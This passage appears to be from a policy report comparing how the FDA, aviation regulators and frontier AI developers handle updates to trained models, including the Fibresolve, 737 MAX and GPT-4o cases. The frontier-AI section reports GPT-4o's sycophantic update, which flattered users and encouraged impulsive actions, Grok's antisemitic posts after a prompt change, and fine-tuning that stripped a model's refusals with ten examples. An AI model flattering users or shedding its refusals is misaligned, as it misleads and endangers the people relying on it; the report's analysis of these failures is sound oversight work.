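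The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in 2023 and issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the agency reissued the document on 18 August 2025. The reissued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

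### The three parts of a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. In the table, sensitivity means the share of unstable patients the software detects.

| Part of the plan | Purpose | Possible content for the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
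| Description of modifications | Lists each planned change, the reason for it and the expected performance | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity no more than a fixed margin below the original |
| Modification protocol | Sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change | Collect new recordings, keep the test patients separate, compare versions, tell hospitals about the update |
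| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer needless alarms, but a risk of missing some patients |

The protocol, the longest part, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. The maker has to specify the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks before it has a new model, which makes it harder to choose a lenient test after seeing the results. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one.

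Updates can be the same on every device or adapted to one hospital or patient. The FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically as it learns in use, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. It treats these changes as more complex and advises makers to discuss them with the agency before applying.

### What may go in

The FDA recommends that makers seek advance approval for only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. These may include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another brand of scanner, adding an input such as the patient's age, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and most changes to its medical indications don't qualify.

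In another of the FDA's examples, a program analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors, and its plan allows the maker to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two new phones that pass the tests without a new application. It must apply to add a thermographic camera, because the plan covers only ordinary cameras, or to offer a version that patients use by themselves, because nobody has assessed the risks of removing the doctor.

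### When a retrained model fails

If a new version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and may not release the change. However, the maker may repeat the test if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) traces this clarification to the final guidance. Repeating the test is reasonable if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the results. But the maker judges its own failures, so a company under pressure could look for an excuse to run the test again.

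A maker must also follow the plan's protocol when it makes a change the plan lists. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model successfully but has to use a different method from the one in the protocol to establish the correct answers, so it probably needs a new application. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order.

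### Fibresolve: a worked case

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and a patient whose scan is unclear may need a surgical biopsy. The software reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. Its test covered 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The company had chosen as endpoints a sensitivity no worse than an expert panel's and a specificity (the share of patients without IPF whom the software does not flag) above 80%. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA objected that using different comparators for the two measures favoured the software. It found that the probable benefit was small and the uncertainty high, and it required a further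 study on modern scans after launch.

The FDA cleared the plan later, on 7 November 2025, 130 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). The company's paper on the update describes the plan as part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's review of the first version does not mention one, and the 2025 clearance calls it an addition. The plan permits a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan.

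*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update. Version 2 combines the original network with a newer type of network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The company trained the new network on the same development patients as before, none of whom were among the 300 test patients, and then ran both versions on those 300.

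| Requirement fixed in advance | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Sensitivity less than 10 points below version 1 | – | 3.6 points higher (95% interval: 1.2 lower to 9.1 higher) |
| Specificity less than 10 points below version 1 | – | 1.4 points higher (95% interval: 0.5 lower to 3.7 higher) |

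Version 2 met all four requirements, but the improvement was small. The two versions agreed on 290 patients. Judging from the published percentages, version 2 corrected eight of the old version's mistakes and made two new ones, too few to rule out chance. Both new mistakes were on thin-slice scans, the only kind for which the FDA authorised the software. On those 137 scans alone, specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extended down to 76%, so they cannot confirm that specificity meets the 80% requirement. Both versions detected only 12% of the IPF patients whose lungs still worked well, so the extra inputs did not help with early disease.

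In practice, the first requirement is stricter than the 10-point margin. To show sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a new version has to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 did. The margin alone would let a new version detect about a quarter fewer patients than version 1. The company chose 10 points because the confidence interval for version 1's sensitivity reached down to 31%, so uncertainty about version 1 allows a new version to perform worse.

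The comparison also has the weaknesses of the original test. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so it is still unclear how well version 2, like its predecessor, works with modern equipment. Reusing these patients for every release would also weaken the test, as with the stop-sign detector's images, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. New test patients would be the best safeguard, but they are expensive here because surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The evidence comes largely from the company, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. Still, the case shows that a plan can handle a substantial change of architecture, with results that outsiders can check against requirements fixed in advance.

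### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues examined the public summaries of all 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a plan in 28 of them, or 17%. Radiology had the most plans, with 15 for its 125 devices (12%), while all other fields together had 13 for 43 devices (30%). American companies accounted for 17 of the 28.

Carvalho and colleagues give a much lower figure of 53 devices of all kinds with plans by the end of 2024, only 15 of which used AI. The two counts cannot both be right, and the difference may come from how each team searched the FDA's records. The total number of authorised machine-learning devices had passed 1,500 by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, but that figure does not show how many have plans. The FDA's database now marks each 510(k) clearance that includes a plan, so a newer count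 should be fairly easy.

Uptake was low partly because the final guidance appeared in December 2024, after companies had prepared nearly all of that year's applications. Almarie and colleagues also suggest that device makers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice.

Other reasons are practical. A company must predict its next changes and design tests for them while still seeking authorisation for the first version. A maker that updates its model once every two years may find it less work to file an ordinary application for each update. Baumhardt regrets that makers cannot establish a plan through a "Special 510(k)", a simplified application for changes to a company's own device. The FDA may also withhold clearance of a plan if the company's quality-control record suggests a serious risk to health.

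### Safety after release

There is little public evidence on whether devices with plans remain safe after several updates. The Fibresolve study compares two versions on stored scans, which is useful before release but does not show what happened to patients afterwards. Adverse-event reports are a poor substitute. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event. If a model begins to miss one more patient in 50, nobody notices the pattern because each doctor sees only an occasional error.

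Outsiders often have no baseline for judging an updated device. Only 49 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had both sensitivity and specificity in their public summaries, and only 26 had information on race or ethnicity. Without these figures, researchers can't tell whether a later version performs worse overall or for one group of patients.

The FDA asks makers how they will monitor each version, detect worse results in particular groups and return to an earlier version if necessary. It also asks whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell those patients about any clinically significant change in their results. That last question is specific to diagnosis, because a patient may still be taking a drug prescribed on the basis of version 1's result, whereas a car's earlier journeys are over by the time its software changes.

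### The EU's shorter rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, which will matter for medical devices once the Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems apply. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

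Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a hospital's scan-reading software can adjust itself to the local scanner without a new assessment if it stays within limits the provider set and documented at the start.

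The Act is less clear about a model that the provider retrains in a data centre and releases in numbered versions. Such a model arguably does not "continue to learn" in use, so its provider would have to rely on the definition's phrase "foreseen or planned". The result should usually be the same, but the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must foresee the changes. A provider might describe the data, tests and limits for each update, or write only that it will retrain the model periodically.

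| Question | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes can a maker plan? | Guidance gives types and examples | No list of types |
| What must the maker describe? | Changes, test methods, pass marks, risks and update procedure | The changes and how the system will stay compliant |
| Which versions must it compare? | New version with the original and the latest | Not specified |
| What if the new version fails? | Record the failure and do not release the change | No specific rule for planned changes |

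Carvalho and colleagues criticise the Act for lacking a clear definition of "substantial". The Act does define the term, but their criticism holds on the crucial point, because the definition gives providers no measure for deciding whether retraining has affected compliance. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the matter. Leaving the details to guidelines makes some sense, since the Act covers recruitment software as well as medical scanners, and one list of permitted changes would not suit both.

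Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so a change that is exempt under the AI Act may still need approval under that regulation. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, argue for compliance checks throughout a system's life instead of mainly one assessment at the start. They also describe a change that neither the device maker nor the hospital controls. If a device uses another company's general-purpose model, that company may retrain the model, which can change how the device behaves. A plan can cover this only if the device maker can keep the old model running until the new one has passed the tests.

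### Changes nobody planned

A plan covers only what the maker foresaw. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do. The maker may not advertise this ability without another application, because the plan contained no tests for it. The restriction is sensible, since predicting instability requires different evidence from detecting it, but it may delay the use of a valuable discovery by months.

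The plan can also become outdated. Medical guidelines for diagnosing IPF changed in 2022, after Imvaria had tested the first version of Fibresolve against experts who followed the older, stricter rules. If a plan had relied on those rules, the maker would have kept testing new versions against an obsolete standard. Updating a plan generally requires a new submission, though a Special 510(k) may be enough. PCCPs therefore allow quick releases while the plan is current, but the tests can change only as fast as the maker and the FDA can review them.

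### Small changes that add up

Several permitted updates can together produce a device very different from the one the FDA reviewed. Fibresolve's plan allows changes to its architecture, training data and inputs, so a later version could share little with the original beyond its purpose and the scan it reads. Aviation regulators face the same problem when small changes accumulate.

Average scores can hide this. Suppose every version of Fibresolve detects 37 of the 83 IPF patients, but each update misses five patients its predecessor detected and detects five others. Sensitivity stays at 44.6%, so every version passes. After five updates, the software could miss 25 of the 37 patients version 2 detected.

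The FDA has several safeguards against gradual change. The impact assessment must consider the combined effect of all planned changes. Comparing each version with the original prevents a long series of small declines in average performance. If the maker later files a new 510(k) with its own earlier device as the predicate, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

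These safeguards have gaps. The public summary of Fibresolve's plan mentions comparing a new version only with the "prior version", although the maker must also repeat the statistical tests from the original authorisation. This made no difference for version 2, whose prior version was the original, but it could matter from version 3 onwards. The baseline can also change once the FDA clears a later application that includes the accumulated changes. The modified device can then serve as a predicate, and the agency does not intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

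A plan could close much of this gap by comparing each new version with the last one the FDA fully reviewed, patient by patient, and limiting the number of regressions. Version 2 of Fibresolve has two regressions among 300 patients. If the limit were six, for example, a version with seven would need a new application even if its average had improved. Because the limit would count only regressions, the maker could still correct any number of old mistakes.

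## Aviation: keeping the trained model fixed

A device maker with an authorised plan can replace its model several times without a new application to the FDA. Aviation regulators allow much less. They have started to accept trained models in aircraft, but only models that finish learning before approval and stay the same in service.

### The case for a fixed design

Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to log those hours. No maker can collect that evidence in service, even for a design that never changes. Confidence therefore has to come from studying the design closely before it flies, and every later change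 puts part of that study in doubt.

Fixed designs also make it easier to learn from faults and accidents. If one crew reports a false warning, the maker knows which other aircraft carry the same software and can alert their operators. After a crash, investigators can run the exact version in a laboratory. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators that copy the aircraft's behaviour, and some of that practice would be misleading if the model later began to react differently.

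Airlines load a new navigation database onto aircraft every 28 days without a new approval for the software that reads it. The supplier can check each runway length in that database against an official publication, but no publication gives the right value for a weight in a neural network.

### Approval under DO-178C

Makers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard published in Europe as ED-12C. It replaced a 1992 edition. The work the standard requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

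| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |

Suppose an alert must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers trace this requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and trace each line back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirement, not from the code, and a tool records which lines the tests run. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for. Under configuration control, every requirement, source file and test has an identified version. Anyone who changes one must do an impact analysis and repeat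 the affected tests.

The first two of these methods don't work for a trained network. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements. Coverage is easy to achieve but almost worthless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can reach 100%. Configuration control still works, since a file of weights can have a version number and a checksum like any other file. Regulators can therefore identify the exact model in use on an aircraft more easily than they can predict its behavior.

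### What the regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper. The second issue (Soudain, *EASA Concept Paper*, March 2024) covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning. EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only up to level C, and models trained without labels only at level D. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A maker can train such a model in a simulator and then freeze it, so it need not learn in flight.

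The concept paper is guidance, which EASA applies project by project until formal rules exist. EASA proposed the first of those rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also decides case by case. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays static in use, from "learning" AI, and calls for different assurance methods for each. The roadmap's reason is that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). The FAA has yet to issue guidance on learning AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals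 will go to static models that nobody updates after deployment.

Both regulators take part in a committee that has been working since 2019 on a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition is limited to supervised offline learning and to level C, according to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for publication in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. An analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

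The limits in the draft standard and EASA's second issue differ slightly. For air traffic equipment, the draft allows software at the second-highest of the four levels, but EASA's second issue does not. A supplier could therefore follow the new standard in full and still have a product that EASA is not ready to approve.

### Retraining between versions

None of these texts forbids a maker from retraining a model on the ground and applying to install the result. EASA expects the maker to be able to trace each version from raw data through training to the delivered file. Changes to the hardware or the development environment need an impact analysis, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The committee's presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified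 model may still have "open problem reports", which are records of known faults. By that reasoning, new weights need their own qualification.

How much the authority then examines depends on the size of the change. US rules let the maker of separately approved equipment introduce minor design changes without the FAA's approval, but a change that calls for a substantially complete new investigation needs a new authorisation. As with cars, it is difficult to decide which kind of change retraining is, and the drafts offer no measure for deciding.

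The FAA also objects that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants figures for the deployed system, such as the expected error, the confidence in that estimate and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A maker that retrained its model could reuse an approved process, but would have to measure these figures again.

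### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces tracing and coverage with "learning assurance", planned work to show that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, illustrates the steps. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored the scores in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for much aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. Their work predates EASA's process but follows much the same steps.

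The maker first sets requirements and defines an operational design domain, here the ranges of distance, angle and speed for the two aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied EASA's approach to a related system, PYCASX, and defined the domain in more detail than earlier descriptions of the same task. The maker then gathers data, checks that it is accurate and covers the domain, and keeps the training and test sets apart. This step is unusually easy for ACAS Xu because the table contains the right answer for every stored encounter. The maker then trains the model offline and records the settings.

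The maker then has to verify the trained model by testing it on separate data, estimating how well the results generalise, and checking that small disturbances do not change the output too much. In the 2017 paper *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford went further and used a mathematical solver to check the ACAS Xu networks over whole ranges of inputs. One rule concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved the rule for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found that a network's advice broke a different rule in an encounter that ordinary tests could easily have missed.

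Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, show that rounding and other differences have not changed its behaviour, and verify the code under DO-178C. Finally, they test the complete system. A proof about one set of weights does not apply to another, so after retraining the maker would have to rerun the solver and the tests that follow.

A real collision-avoidance network would probably exceed the level C limit. The FAA has so far worked with a simpler network from Collins Aerospace that, at level D, can only recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on the evidence the network needs, which includes its design domain, training data and test results. Collins had to meet the full rigour even though the network is a small part of a larger program.

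Both networks imitate an existing calculation. Their makers know the right answers and don't keep receiving new road scenes to learn from, so they have little reason to retrain. A camera model that recognises runways would be closer to the pedestrian detectors in cars, so these two examples give weaker support for keeping such a model fixed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Keeping a design fixed between approvals helps only if someone examines the changes properly. The Boeing 737 MAX had no trained model, but its flight-control software changed in stages that nobody reviewed as a whole. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

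The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Under the changed-product rule, a maker needs a new type certificate only if a change is so extensive that the regulator must investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Otherwise the maker can apply to amend the old certificate. Changed areas must generally meet current requirements, while unaffected areas can keep older ones, and the maker can ask for exceptions where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA approved the 737 MAX under an amended certificate in 2017.

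The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. Boeing added a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and expanded the function in 2016.

| | Original MCAS | Expanded MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | High speed | High and low speed |
| Trigger | Angle-of-attack sensor and high g-load | One angle-of-attack sensor |
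| Largest tail movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

On both fatal flights, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The software did what its requirements specified, so tracing the code to those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the expansion of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew of the expansion, but key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about it. The panel concluded that the changed-product process did not adequately address cumulative effects,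 and recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

The NTSB found a similar gap in the safety assessment. Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, which also set off several other cockpit warnings. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time.

The rule was only one of the causes. A congressional committee's 2020 report described commercial pressure and internal minutes from 2013 that contained a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. A full certification based on the same assumptions about pilots might also have passed the aircraft, but it would have given reviewers more reason to ask what MCAS could do by then, instead of what had changed since the last document.

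Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Makers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The Act also required the FAA to improve its process for certifying changed products and to evaluate proposed changes in relation to the whole aircraft. It required the FAA to mandate safety management systems, and it barred the agency from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after two years. In December 2022 Congress lifted that deadline for two unfinished versions of the MAX but required extra safety equipment across the MAX fleet.

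### What the old versions cost

When an approved design has a fault, aircraft keep flying with it unchanged until its replacement is ready. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing began work on a correction to MCAS, and the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The correction was still unfinished when a second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first.

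Less dramatic delays can last much longer. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both crews had descended, one following its collision-avoidance equipment and the other following the air traffic controller. The equipment failed to reverse its advice. Standards bodies published an improved version in 2008, and an EU regulation of 2011 gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it. Certification accounts for only part of those 13 years, since development and installation also took time. A wait that long would matter far more for a trained model that improves every few months.

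Expensive approvals also give makers a reason to describe a change as small, as Boeing's minutes show. Regulators can counter this incentive by making routine re-examination cheap. For functions that could bring down an aircraft, the delay is usually worth accepting, because no fleet could safely fly long enough to reveal a rare new fault. The case for accepting delay is much weaker for an advisory tool at level D, where a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation and an outdated model wastes fuel on every flight.

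## Frontier AI models: what triggers a new safety assessment

Aviation authorities can insist on a fixed model partly because the first candidates for approval gain little from retraining. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, compete by changing them, and few of those changes need anyone's permission. Instead, company policies and some recent laws contain triggers, conditions that require a new safety assessment or report. A trigger may be an increase in computing power, the passing of a set number of months, or a judgement that the model has become more capable.

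### What changes after release

Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, further training shapes how it answers, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer prefers. The developer then adds a system prompt (instructions given to the model before each conversation), tools such as a web browser, and often a memory of earlier conversations.

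| Change | New weights? | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Yes | Abilities that nobody has tested |
| More post-training | Yes | Better reasoning, or a different attitude to the user |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Yes, in the customer's version | Loss of trained refusals |
| New system prompt | No | Different behaviour in every conversation at once |
| New tools or memory | No | The model can act on advice it could previously only give |

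Post-training alone can produce a very different model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Removing safeguards takes far less training than adding abilities. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents, and the model began to comply with requests it had been trained to refuse.

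An AI product's behavior can change even if the model's weights don't. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for several hours. The company blamed new instructions introduced by a change in surrounding code, and said the underlying model was not the cause. An assessor who had recorded only the version of the weights would have found no difference. To identify what they assessed, assessors also need to record the system prompt, tools and memory settings.

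### Faster releases and harder measurements

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, then previewed the more capable Mythos on 7 April. That is a new top model every 80 days on average. Counting only numbered releases understates the pace of change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year without changing the model's name.

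METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, according to Understanding AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

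A faster doubling time changes what a calendar-based trigger allows to happen between assessments:

| Time between assessments | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

A rule that requires an assessment every six months now permits about as much growth as a yearly rule did at the older rate. Growth is also uneven. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos, read from a graph of Anthropic's own measurements. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, but this one took 61 days.

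Triggers based on capability have a different weakness: they depend on tests that can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a model that completes nearly all of them could have a time horizon of ten hours or a hundred. Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare because people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two attempts at each, would need more than 3,200 hours of human work.

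AI cannot yet take over much of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer may therefore find it easy to show that a new version codes better but much harder to show whether its judgement has changed.

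### From numbers to judgement in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All three began with numerical triggers and later replaced them with wording that leaves more to the company's judgment.

| Framework | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
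| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier models, major changes in deployment, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
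| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external release, then later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |

Under Anthropic's former rule, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this condition if it showed an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risky fields, or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so it rises fourfold if a developer doubles the computing power and uses it twice as efficiently. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts or tools. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure such improvements.

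This rule compared each model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small updates could not go unreviewed forever. But post-training gains were hard to express as a multiple of compute, and an outsider would have struggled to check the company's estimate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports that each cover all the company's deployed models. This suits a company that releases models every 80 days, and the reports can take account of how people use the models. But two or three top models may be released in a six-month interval between reports, and Anthropic itself judges whether one of them is capable enough to need further analysis sooner. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised version 3.0 and found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent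 audits and clear authority over decisions.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers more kinds of change than the old compute rule. It covers new features or access to fine-tuning if these make the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The second condition is partly circular, because the company has to test an update to find out whether capability has risen unexpectedly. Quick automated tests can do this first check, but they cannot detect a change that nobody wrote a test for.

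### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after publishing that framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

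The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so rewarding their approval can train a model to agree with them. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

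OpenAI's usual review had several parts:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Scored evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | Whether people liked the new version | Positive |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm from malicious users, and answers to high-stakes questions | No test for sycophancy |
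| Hands-on use by experts | General behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model better at pleasing people, a trial that measures whether people are pleased will show an improvement. The testers gave the only useful warning, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

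The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was fast, like Tesla's in 2021, and possible only because OpenAI still had a working earlier version. But by then hundreds of millions of people could have encountered the faulty version, and users have little reason to complain about answers that flatter them.

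OpenAI then said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the scores are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- let volunteers try some versions early
- announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time

These changes are sensible, and the new tests should catch the same regression if it returns. The next unexpected shift in behaviour may be of a different kind, so it matters more that a tester's unexplained doubt can now delay a release, though the company that wants to release the update still makes the decision.

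A trigger based on capability would probably have missed this update, which made the model worse in a way that capability tests do not measure and did not make it much more capable. OpenAI's framework focuses on severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and an update can leave those risks unchanged while harming people who ask for advice about their health or their families. To catch this kind of regression, a trigger would have to depend on changes in behaviour, or apply whenever the developer retrains the model.

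### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies show they comply. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

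A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in capabilities after more post-training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were unsound. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This wording covers most of the changes listed earlier, including some that do not change the weights. UL 4600 similarly ties updates to claims in a safety case.

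For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It need not do so if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The last exemption lets a company carry old evidence forward. The company must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
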